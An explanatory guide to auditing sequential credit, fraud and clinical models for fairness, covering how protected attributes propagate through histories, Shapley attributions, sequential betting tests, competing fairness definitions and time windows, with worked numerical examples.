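# Auditing sequential decision models for fairness by tracing protected attributes over time

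## What a sequential model is and what the audit asks

A sequential model is a model whose output depends on an ordered history of inputs. Banks use sequential models to flag payments as fraudulent, lenders use them to estimate who will default, and hospital researchers have built them to estimate, hour by hour, which intensive-care patients are likely to die. A fairness audit of such a model examines whether a protected attribute affects the decisions, by what route, and how much the decisions differ between groups. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which the law or the audit's terms restrict unfair treatment.

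A sequential model is harder to audit than one that scores each person from a single form, because its decisions also depend on past inputs. If a bank removes age from today's inputs, age can still affect today's score through last month's inputs.

### How a history becomes a score

Recurrent networks process events one at a time. At each step, the network updates its hidden state, an internal summary of past inputs, by combining it with the new event. It computes the score from the final hidden state. Basic recurrent networks have trouble with long sequences because the error signal that trains them tends to vanish or explode as it travels back to early events. Two variants, the GRU and the LSTM, add learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state the network keeps at each step. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* compares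 both with the basic network on intensive-care data.

A toy lender shows the mechanism with numbers small enough to check by hand:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t + 0.2a, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is a measure of missed payments in month $t$, and $a$ is 1 for applicants in group B and 0 for applicants in group A. The hidden state after three months, $h_3$, serves as the risk score. Take an applicant whose missed-payment measures are 1, 0 and 1. In group A the hidden state runs 1, 0.5, 1.25. In group B, with the same payments, it runs 1.2, 0.8, 1.6. Writing the recursion out gives

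$$h_3 = 0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3 + 0.35a$$

so older payments count for less, and membership of group B adds 0.35 whatever the payments were. Real networks carry many numbers in the hidden state and do not unroll into anything this tidy, which is why auditors need indirect methods.

In practice, earlier events can affect a model's score more than the latest one. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) examined a GRU that a bank used to detect account takeovers, where a thief gains control of a customer's account. In the sequences the model flagged, earlier events accounted for 59% of the score on average, and the latest event for 41%. In patient monitoring, *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses two LSTMs, one for death and one for discharge within 48 hours. Each takes a 48-hour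 window of sixteen variables, and in deployment both run again every hour.

Transformers take in the whole history at once instead of keeping a running summary, and a mechanism called attention lets the representation of each event draw on those of other events. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking transformer trained at Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The model turns each field of an event into one or more tokens that combine the field's name with its value, and it encodes the event's time separately. One encoder handles the customer's profile (plan, service region, balance band), a second handles each event in isolation, and a third joins the profile summary to the event summaries, using the time between each event and the most recent one. The same network then supports credit scoring and fraud detection. Adding the profile encoder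 to the smallest version raised its fraud recall by 85.6% relative to a version with events alone, so a few slow-changing facts about a person can matter a lot even when the model also has a long record of transactions.

An auditor should expect to encounter both recurrent networks and transformers. *TREASURE* (2025), which presents Visa's payment transformer, describes recurrent networks as the common choice in transaction models. *CADENCE* (2026) lists transformers trained on raw transaction histories at Revolut, Visa, Nubank and Featurespace.

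### How a protected attribute reaches the decision

The simplest route is direct input, where the attribute is one of the fields the model receives. In the toy lender, the attribute enters every month through the term $0.2a$. An attribute can also enter just once, at the start of a sequence. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a transformer trained on the records of 118 million patients. Each patient's sequence opens with tokens for sex, race and age at first encounter, and every later prediction can draw on them.

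Earlier inputs also influence the score through the hidden state. Suppose the lender deletes $a$ from the inputs in month three but not in months one and two. The direct contribution of 0.2 disappears, but 0.15 remains in the score because the hidden state still carries the influence of $a$ from the earlier months. Inspecting only the current inputs would not reveal this influence. Transformers have no such hidden state, but the same practical problem arises because the model can still use tokens from earlier events when it computes today's score.

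Deleting $a$ from all three months removes the whole 0.35, but the scores may still differ because the model still uses proxies, which are inputs that carry information about the protected attribute. If members of group B tend to get their wages after the payment date, their $x_t$ will tend to be higher, and so will their scores. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) states that, in practice, the sensitive attribute causally influences nearly every human characteristic. If so, few inputs are entirely free of this problem. Inspecting the model cannot settle whether a particular proxy is also a legitimate reason for a decision.

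These routes all lead from the person to the decision, but in many settings the decision also affects the person. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default, a pattern that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the feature feedback loop. A refused applicant's score can't change in either of these ways. If the model refuses group B more often in March, the input data will include the resulting difference by September, and it will look like an ordinary difference in credit history.

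Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied how this affects the choice of a lending policy. They started with policies that each represented a best available trade-off between the lender's losses and fairness on historical data, then evaluated each policy on the population it would itself produce. Some of the policies were no longer among the best trade-offs. On FICO credit-score data, with costs that arise only from accepted applicants, a fairer policy was at least as good on both counts as policies that gave fairness a small weight, and better on one. When the lender's loss counts wrongful refusals as well as bad loans, they found that the loss can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy. The gap between groups that an auditor measures on last year's applicants may therefore differ from the gap that the policy creates. The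 toy lender has no feedback, since its formula takes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ as given.

The model's decisions also affect the evidence available to an auditor. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in fraud detection, the bank learns whether the transactions it flags and checks were fraudulent. The rest stay unverified unless someone checks at random or a customer reports a loss. An auditor comparing error rates between groups therefore works with records that the model helped select.

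### Fixed, changing and safety-critical attributes

These models usually treat race and sex as constants. Age changes, but people stay in the same relative order, as *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) notes. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* assumes that the sensitive attribute never changes, but concedes that this is controversial because social categories have unstable boundaries. Cimpean and colleagues instead put a time stamp on group membership. For example, an applicant may be older when reapplying for the same job, and a customer may make one payment from another continent while travelling. The time stamp seems safer for an audit because it lets the auditor count each decision under the group the person belonged to at that moment.

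The distinction also affects how to interpret an attribute's influence over time. In the toy lender, $a$ never changes, yet its influence of 0.35 splits into 0.05 from month one, 0.10 from month two and 0.20 from month three. These differences reflect how the model weights the months, not any change in the applicant. Pardo and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting one overall effect for age and hour-by-hour effects only for variables that change.

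Safety-critical attributes call for the opposite test. These are inputs that must influence the output for the system to be safe, such as a recorded allergy in a system that helps to choose drugs, so an influence of zero is alarming. Pardo and colleagues built a check of this sort into their system: if a patient died with low blood pressure while on vasopressors (drugs that raise it), the check fails unless the explanation shows those variables increasing the predicted risk. Comet's inputs include race, but its developers left out allergies and vital signs, and Waxler and colleagues did not evaluate performance within subgroups of patients. Anyone who built a prescribing aid on that version would need to justify the use of race and add the missing clinical inputs.

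Age can fall under both headings. It is a sensible predictor of death in intensive care but a suspect reason to block a bank transfer, so the auditor has to classify attributes separately for each use of a model, before looking at the results.

### Attribution, baseline and the Shapley value

Auditors use attributions to quantify how much an attribute influenced a score. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to one output, relative to a baseline, which is the value the method substitutes for an input it treats as absent. Isolating one input's contribution is difficult because inputs interact, so the contribution depends on which others are already present.

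A fraud model might have two inputs, an unusually large amount and an unfamiliar device. With both at their baseline values, the score is 0.10. The large amount alone raises it to 0.30, the unfamiliar device alone to 0.20, and both together to 0.80. If the amount comes first, it adds 0.20 and the device then adds 0.50. If the device comes first, it adds 0.10 and the amount then adds 0.60. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each input's contribution over the two orders, giving 0.40 for the amount and 0.30 for the device.

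With more inputs the recipe is the same. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and give the Shapley value of input $i$ among $n$ inputs as

$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order. It is the average marginal contribution over all orders. Histories make the number of orders large very quickly. Two features over three months give six cells (a cell is one feature at one time step) and already 720 orders.

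The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to the score minus the baseline score. In the fraud example, 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80 − 0.10.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nullity: an input that never changes the output, whatever else is present, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs get equal shares.

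The symmetry axiom is awkward for fairness work. If an applicant's group and postcode carry identical information, the axiom can split the credit evenly between them, even though the group may be the reason for the postcode and never the reverse. Frye and colleagues therefore drop the axiom and weight the feature orderings by what is known about cause and effect.

Attributions also depend on the baseline. With group A as the baseline ($a = 0$), the toy lender's output for a group B applicant has an attribution of 0.35 to group membership. If the baseline is instead the average applicant in an evenly split population ($a = 0.5$), that attribution is 0.175, and the one for a group A applicant is −0.175. The model is the same in both cases, so an attribution is almost meaningless without its baseline.

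Common choices for the comparison input are a vector of zeros and the average of the training data, which Bento and colleagues use. Pardo and colleagues reject an empty record because it would describe a patient with a blood pressure of 0 mmHg, and instead compare with a typical patient from the same unit. Averages and random replacements can also create impossible cases when inputs depend on each other. Frye and colleagues note that replacing inputs independently in census data can produce a husband who has never married. The model's output for such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

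### Two senses of "sequential audit"

So far "sequential" has described the model, but in statistics it more often describes the test. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, consider an auditor who receives a deployed model's decisions as they arrive and wants to stop as soon as there is enough evidence of unfairness. The model need not be sequential and may be one that assesses each person once.

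Ordinary tests fix the sample size in advance, so they do not allow an auditor to keep checking as decisions arrive. An auditor who ran a 5% test on a fresh batch of decisions every month would have about a 40% chance of rejecting a fair model at least once within ten months ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Repeatedly testing one growing dataset raises the error rate less, but still above 5%. A sequential test at level $\alpha$ has at most an $\alpha$ chance of *ever* rejecting a fair model, over any number of checks.

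Chugg and colleagues get this guarantee by imagining a gambler who bets that the model is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on pairs of decisions, one from each group. If she stakes half her wealth on group A doing better, a pair in which the model approves A and refuses B multiplies her wealth by 1.5, the reverse pair multiplies it by 0.5, and a pair with equal decisions leaves it unchanged. If the two approval rates are equal, she cannot expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check her wealth after every pair and declare the model unfair if it reaches 20. Eight pairs favouring A, with none favouring B, are enough. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) applies the same method to several streams of data at once.

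*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests whether a model's gap exceeds a set tolerance, because regulators may accept a small gap. The auditor queries a credit-approval model one case at a time, and after each answer compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap within it. The audit stops when the evidence clearly favours either conclusion or the query budget runs out. Audits of models with gaps close to the tolerance often ended without a verdict. The stopping boundaries are working thresholds and lack the betting test's exact error guarantee, which an auditor expecting a legal challenge should weigh.

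A sequential test is a statistical procedure, distinct from the audit of a sequential model. It can be part of such an audit, as when a regulator monitors the alarms of a recurrent fraud model month by month. The test detects a gap but does not show where in the history it arises. Attributions across time steps can locate that source, though they do not detect the gap itself.

### The order of work

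An audit of a sequential model begins with the choice of a fairness definition, because all later measurements depend on it. Equal approval rates, for example, are a different target from equal treatment of people who would repay. The auditor then computes a trace, which lays out the attributions of one attribute across the time steps, and interprets it using what is known about proxies and causal order. A trace can be wrong about the model, so the auditor next changes the inputs and checks whether the score moves as the trace predicts. The auditor then changes the attribute and recomputes the history that would have followed, since a person in another group might also have had different payments. These steps need to come before the auditor measures the gap between groups, splits it by cause, and decides which claims about fairness the evidence supports.

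## Choosing a fairness definition for decisions made over time

A fairness definition for a sequential model must specify what should be equal between groups and over what period. Most published definitions specify only the first, because researchers wrote them for a single round of decisions. Two auditors can therefore apply the same definition to the same lender and disagree if one looks at March and the other at the whole year.

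The examples below use an invented lender that receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 50 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 would. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. In the formulas, $G$ is an applicant's group, $Y$ is 1 for someone who would repay, and $\hat Y$ is 1 for someone the lender approves.

### Definitions that compare rates

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

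$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)$$

The lender satisfies demographic parity by approving 40 applicants from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro repeat two objections to this rule in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). First, the lender could pick the 40 best applicants from group A and 40 roughly at random from group B. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on group B. Second, a lender that could foresee every default would break the rule, because it would approve 50 people in one group and 30 in the other.

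US employment practice compares the same rates as a ratio. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Fairness researchers now use the rule well outside hiring. Its legal basis may be weakening. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. An auditor can still compute the ratio, but should check how a regulator or court would currently treat it.

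Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=B)$$

The lender satisfies it by approving 40 of the 50 repayers in group A and 24 of the 30 in group B, or 80% of each. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=B),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

The lender must now also approve the same share of defaulters in each group. For example, it could approve 10 of the 50 in group A and 14 of the 70 in group B, which is 20% of each. Hardt and colleagues proposed both definitions, partly because a perfect predictor satisfies them.

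Calibration concerns scores rather than decisions. If $R$ is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, calibration within groups requires, for every score $r$,

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid R=r,G=B)=r$$

If scores are calibrated within each group, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 in each group go on to repay. Without calibration, users have an incentive to interpret the same score differently for the two groups, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

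### Why the rate definitions conflict

The lender that satisfies equalized odds approves 50 people in group A, of whom 40 repay, and 38 people in group B, of whom 24 repay. Therefore, 80% of approved applicants repay in group A and 63% in group B. The approval rates also differ, and their ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule.

Better modelling would not remove this conflict unless it made the predictions perfect. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives an identity that holds within any group:

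$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of approved applicants who repay. FPR is the share of defaulters the lender approves, and FNR is the share of repayers it refuses. If PPV is the same in both groups but $p$ differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across groups. For example, if 80% of approved applicants repay in each group and the lender approves 80% of repayers in each, it approves 20% of defaulters in group A and 8.6% in group B.

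The same paper applies the identity to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If both groups had equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version for scores. They ask for calibration together with two balance conditions, under which repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters. Call these averages $x$ and $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

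$$px+(1-p)y=p$$

This must hold for two different values of $p$ with the same $x$ and $y$, which forces $x=1$ and $y=0$. So the three conditions are compatible only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

Demographic parity has its own conflict with equalized odds. When the error rates are equal, the approval rates differ by

$$(p_A-p_B)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

where TPR, the share of repayers approved, is $1-\mathrm{FNR}$. For the lender this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the difference between 50% and 38%. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often, in which case its decisions carry no information about repayment. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concentrates on this pair of definitions because of their use in current practice. According to the summary of earlier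 results in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration is incompatible.

How much the impossibility result matters depends on the size of the base-rate gap. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities and found many models that approximately satisfied supposedly incompatible definitions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that approximately meeting all three of their fairness conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These findings are consistent. With base rates of 50% and 48%, equalized odds would leave an approval gap of at most two percentage points, which most auditors would tolerate. An auditor should therefore check the base rates before accepting the impossibility result as an excuse for a large disparity.

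Two apparent solutions have drawbacks. A lender can equalise error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but two applicants with the same score can then get different answers. Resampling the data until the base rates match is worse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring study in which resampling appeared to produce parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

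### Definitions that need a causal model

Rates alone can mislead an auditor about why a gap exists. Women at Berkeley once had a lower overall admission rate than men, but they had applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether the overall gap counts as discrimination depends on whether it is acceptable for gender to affect admission through department choice.

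Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use this case to introduce resolving variables, through which a protected attribute is allowed to affect the decision. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the causal graph contains a path

$$G\to V_1\to\cdots\to V_k\to\hat Y\qquad\text{with no } V_i \text{ resolving}$$

where each arrow means "causes" and a direct arrow from $G$ to $\hat Y$ also counts. At Berkeley, with department choice as a resolving variable, only an effect of gender that bypassed department choice would be unresolved. If the auditor accepts no resolving variables, the definition becomes a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only one, it becomes a counterpart of equalized odds.

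Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of groups, features, predictions and outcomes can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination exists, because different causal structures can produce identical data. An auditor who wants to use this definition must therefore defend a causal graph before testing the model, for instance with Shapley values that respect causal order.

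Proxy discrimination reverses the default. It permits every route except those through variables the auditor has labelled as proxies. For a proxy $Q$, such as the applicant's name, its absence requires

$$P(\hat Y\mid do(Q=q))=P(\hat Y\mid do(Q=q'))$$

for all values $q$ and $q'$, where $do(Q=q)$ means setting the proxy to $q$ from outside. Kilbertus and colleagues favour such tests partly because it is much easier to say what changing a name would involve than what changing a person's race would.

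Counterfactual fairness is about individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that for a person with features $x$ in group $g$, and for any other group $g'$,

$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g}=1\mid X=x,G=g)=P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}=1\mid X=x,G=g)$$

The right-hand side describes the same person if they had belonged to $g'$ and everything that group membership affects had changed accordingly. Computing it requires a causal model that can be used to infer the person's unobserved traits.

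Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges members of that race, even though it doesn't use race as an input. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear version of the example, adding race to the regression removes the unfairness, because the model can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

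Researchers dispute how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The modification matters for an audit because an unmodified algorithm can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, a lender that approves the best 40% of group A and a random 40% of group B satisfies demographic parity, but a strong applicant from group A would have faced a lottery in group B. An audit that compared only approval rates would miss this.

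### Choosing the stretch of time

Each definition needs a time window. For demographic parity, let $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the applicants from each group so far, and let $n_A^1$ and $n_B^1$ count those approved. The main versions are:

- Per step: the gap $\Delta_t$ between approval rates among the people who receive decisions at step $t$.
- Cumulative: the gap over all decisions up to step $t$, $\Delta_{1:t}=n_A^1/n_A-n_B^1/n_B$.
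- Fixed or bounded horizon: $|\Delta_{1:T}|\le\kappa$ at a chosen step $T$, where $\kappa$ is the tolerance.
- Limit: $\Delta_{1:T}\to 0$ as $T\to\infty$.

In the research literature, "cumulative" can also refer to disparities added up over time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) lists earlier work that adds up the disparities from all steps, and other work that gives later ones less weight. If the auditor adds signed gaps, a bad month for group A can cancel a bad month for group B, so adding absolute values is safer.

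*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) shows that measuring fairness only at the end of a process can miss unequal treatment along the way. In its example, two plans each distribute 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The first sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B. The second sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, country B has none at the halfway point. This difference shows up in a monthly check but not in the final totals. The fairness of the third shipment also depends on who received the first two, so an auditor who sees only the current state cannot judge it.

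In Alamdari and colleagues' terms, long-term fairness is checked at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness after every decision. Their version of bounded fairness is checked when a condition is met, such as the delivery of each million doses. They also separate the measure of how each party is doing, the rule that combines those measures, and the times when the rule applies. An audit plan should state all of these. Averaging monthly results, for instance, can obscure one terrible month among eleven good ones.

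#### Fairness in the limit and unfair short runs

A fairness definition that applies only in the limit allows any amount of unfairness during a finite initial period. A lender could refuse every applicant from group B in its first thousand decisions and treat the groups equally from then on. Its cumulative gap would still shrink to zero, but that would not help the applicants it had refused.

Short runs can be uneven even when the decision rule never changes. Suppose a model approves 30% of each group and an auditor looks at 50 decisions per group. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than ten percentage points in about 23% of such runs, by the normal approximation to the binomial. With 1,000 decisions per group, a gap that large will almost never occur.

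*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) measured how often trained classifiers exceeded a fairness tolerance in short simulated runs of decisions. The tests used four standard datasets, including census income and German credit data, and tolerances from 5 to 20 percentage points. The classifiers exceeded the tolerance in 44% of cases for demographic parity, with runs of 100 decisions, and 65% for equal opportunity, with runs of 75. When the researchers added a "shield", a program that overrides some decisions to keep the final gap within the tolerance, every run passed. Some of the original violations may be sampling noise, so a violation in a single run of 100 decisions is weak evidence that a model favours a group.

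Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, distinguishes these two uses of a finite check. If a company has seen three candidates from each group and hired one from one group and two from the other, the acceptance rates differ by one third, but it is far too early to call this bias. If the rates are still one third and two thirds after 1,000 candidates, an underlying bias is likely. He also argues that a considerable gap at the horizon is a problem in itself, even if the rates would eventually converge. The auditor should say whether the check is meant to support a claim about the underlying rule or about what happened to these applicants, because only the first needs a statistical test.

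#### Fairness up to step T and bias afterwards

A fixed horizon has the opposite weakness, because a requirement that covers the first 1,000 decisions places no restriction on decision 1,001. A lender that knows the audit date could treat the groups equally until then and refuse applicants from group B from the next day.

Periodic fairness repeats the cumulative check at $T$, $2T$, $3T$ and so on, which differs from checking each period separately. In an example adapted from Cano and colleagues, a lender makes ten decisions per period. In the first period, one applicant from group A and nine from group B apply, and the lender refuses them all. In the second, nine from group A and one from group B apply, and the lender approves them all. The gap is zero within each period, but over both periods the lender has approved 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The Berkeley figures show a similar pattern,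 with departments in place of periods.

Cano and colleagues prove that checking each period separately is enough if the two groups are equal in number in every period, counting all applicants for demographic parity and only applicants who would repay for equal opportunity. When the mix of groups changes over the year, the auditor also needs the pooled figure.

A pooled figure can also hide an unfair period. Cano Córdoba describes a tolerance of 0.2 and a first period with acceptance rates of 50% for group A and 35% for group B. The cumulative rule then allows rates of 50% and 72% in the next period, a gap of 22 points in favor of group B. If the groups are equal in size, the pooled rates are 50% and 53.5%. The second period may compensate group B as a whole, but it doesn't help the people refused in the first. It also exposes group A applicants to a gap that would fail a separate check of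 each period.

#### What time changes in the other definitions

Equal opportunity and equalized odds can be measured over the same time windows, but the auditor must wait for outcomes. A loan approved in March may not default until the following year, and the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. The auditor therefore usually can't calculate a per-step figure for last month. Over a long horizon, who counts as a good borrower may also change.

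A score can be calibrated over a year but miscalibrated in every month. Suppose 80% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay in the first half of the year and 60% in the second, with equal numbers of applicants in each half. The pooled repayment rate is 70%, which matches the score. The auditor should check calibration separately by period and group, and ask for a limit only if the model and population are stable enough to make it meaningful.

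For counterfactual fairness, the auditor has to choose when the change in group begins. If the group changes only at the latest step, the toy lender's hidden state will still carry the influence of earlier months. The auditor can test each decision under the changed history (the per-step version), compare the whole sequence of decisions (the fixed-horizon version), or check whether the difference eventually disappears (the limit version). Cumulative scores can be misleading, since an early refusal and a later approval can cancel out in the total.

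Unresolved discrimination depends on paths in the causal graph, so it cannot be averaged over time, and the paths get longer as the sequence of decisions does. For example, a path can run from group membership through a refusal in January and a thin credit record in June to a decision in July. An auditor who accepts credit history as a resolving variable also accepts the effect of the January refusal. It seems better to classify the variable separately at each step and to extend the graph back to the first decision that could have shaped it.

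### Three fair rounds and an unfair process

Screening in rounds shows how per-step and whole-process measures can disagree even if nobody's qualifications change. Suppose 8,000 people from each group enter a hiring process with three rounds. Each round passes 50% of the remaining candidates from group A and 45% of those from group B:

| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio in this round | Ratio since the start |
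|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 8,000 | 8,000 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Round 2 | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Round 3 | 1,000 | 729 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Each round passes the four-fifths benchmark with a ratio of 0.9, but the whole process fails it because the ratios multiply to $0.9^3=0.729$. Keeping the overall ratio at 0.8 would require a ratio of about 0.93 in each of three equally selective rounds, or about 0.96 in each of five.

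The result also depends on whether the auditor uses a ratio or a difference. Each round has a gap of five percentage points. Over the whole process, group A succeeds 12.5% of the time and group B 9.1%, a gap of 3.4 points. An auditor who allows a five-point gap would conclude that the process is fairer than any of its rounds, even though the ratio of the two overall rates fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio is usually more informative for highly selective processes, because the difference between two small rates is always small.

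The calculation requires records that follow people from the first round to the last. If a recruitment firm runs the first round and the employer runs the others, both may lack these records, and each can truthfully report that its own part passes.

### When decisions change later qualifications

In the hiring example, the candidates stay the same, whereas loan decisions affect applicants' later credit scores. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. An approved borrower's expected score change is $50q-100(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance of repayment, so approval lowers the borrower's score on average when $q$ is below two thirds. If the lender reaches equal opportunity by approving people in group B with a 60% chance of repayment, their scores fall by 10 points on average. Group B then looks riskier in the next round, even though the lender met its fairness target.

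Researchers described this mechanism several years ago. Valdrighi and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2018) and D'Amour and colleagues (2020) with showing that fairness at each decision round does not guarantee fairness in the long term. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, added that a decision rule can change who stays in the population at all. In their model, the number of users in group $k$ follows

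$$N_k(t+1)=N_k(t)\,\pi_k(t)+\beta_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share who stay and $\beta_k$ the number of new arrivals. Suppose 100 people from each group arrive every month, and 90% of group A and 80% of group B stay. The groups settle at 1,000 and 500 users. A model trained to minimise average error over everyone then gives group A more weight, which can make it less accurate for group B and drive more of them away. Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the imbalance keeps growing in the same direction, even if every decision satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity. They found that the definition has to equalise whatever makes people stay or leave. If inaccurate speech recognition drives users away, for instance, equal approval rates are beside the point.

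More recent work tries to measure the long-term effect directly. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, define long-term fairness as an equal expected gain in qualifications. If $g(x_t,x_{t+1})$ is the change in a person's qualification from one step to the next, the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t,x_{t+1})\right]$$

must be the same for both groups when the policy is applied. They split any difference into a direct effect of the decisions, a delayed effect through people's changed circumstances, and a spurious effect due to the environment alone. If credit scores in group A would rise faster than those in group B even with no loans, that difference belongs to the spurious part. The split helps the auditor avoid blaming the lender for a trend it did not cause, though the lender may still have a duty to avoid making it worse.

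Short-term and long-term fairness sometimes conflict. Lear and Zhang cite a study in which banning any direct effect of the protected attribute on decisions could hinder long-term fairness. Their own analysis suggests that the conflict can be avoided, at least when the short-term criterion is benefit fairness, which concerns equity in the outcomes of decisions.

Valdrighi and colleagues keep a limit on the gap at every step, but choose the policy by considering its effect on later steps. A policy may yield a lower return now if it moves the population towards a state in which fairness will reduce the return less. One of their measures is qualification parity, which compares the share of each group that would repay at step $t$. In partly simulated environments, their method was nearly as fair as a system with access to every outcome.

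Current research treats fairness at each round as a possible requirement, but not as sufficient evidence of long-term fairness. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, which rely on assumptions about how people respond to decisions. An auditor who claims that a real lending policy is fair in the long term needs repeated observations of the same people, and should report how the conclusion changes under other assumptions about their response. The auditor should also define "long-term fairness", since Alamdari and colleagues use it for a check at the end of a process, while Lear and Zhang use it for equal gains.

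### Matching the definition to the question

How a model is used narrows the choice of fairness definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because the main harm is a missed case. It emphasises equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score read by a doctor who applies one threshold. The auditor should choose the definition, time window and tolerance before seeing the results, because almost any model will pass under some combination if enough are tried.

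| Auditor's question | Definition and window | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the groups receive approvals at the same rate this month? | Demographic parity per step, as a difference or a four-fifths ratio | Decisions, group membership and dates |
| Does the whole screening process favour one group? | Demographic parity from first round to last | Records that link each person across rounds |
| Do people who would repay have the same chance of a loan? | Equal opportunity over a horizon long enough for outcomes to arrive | Decisions, groups and repayment outcomes, with a method for refused applicants |
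| Are both kinds of error equally common in each group? | Equalized odds over the same horizon | The same data, for repayers and defaulters |
| Does a score mean the same thing in each group? | Calibration within groups, by period | Scores, groups and later outcomes |
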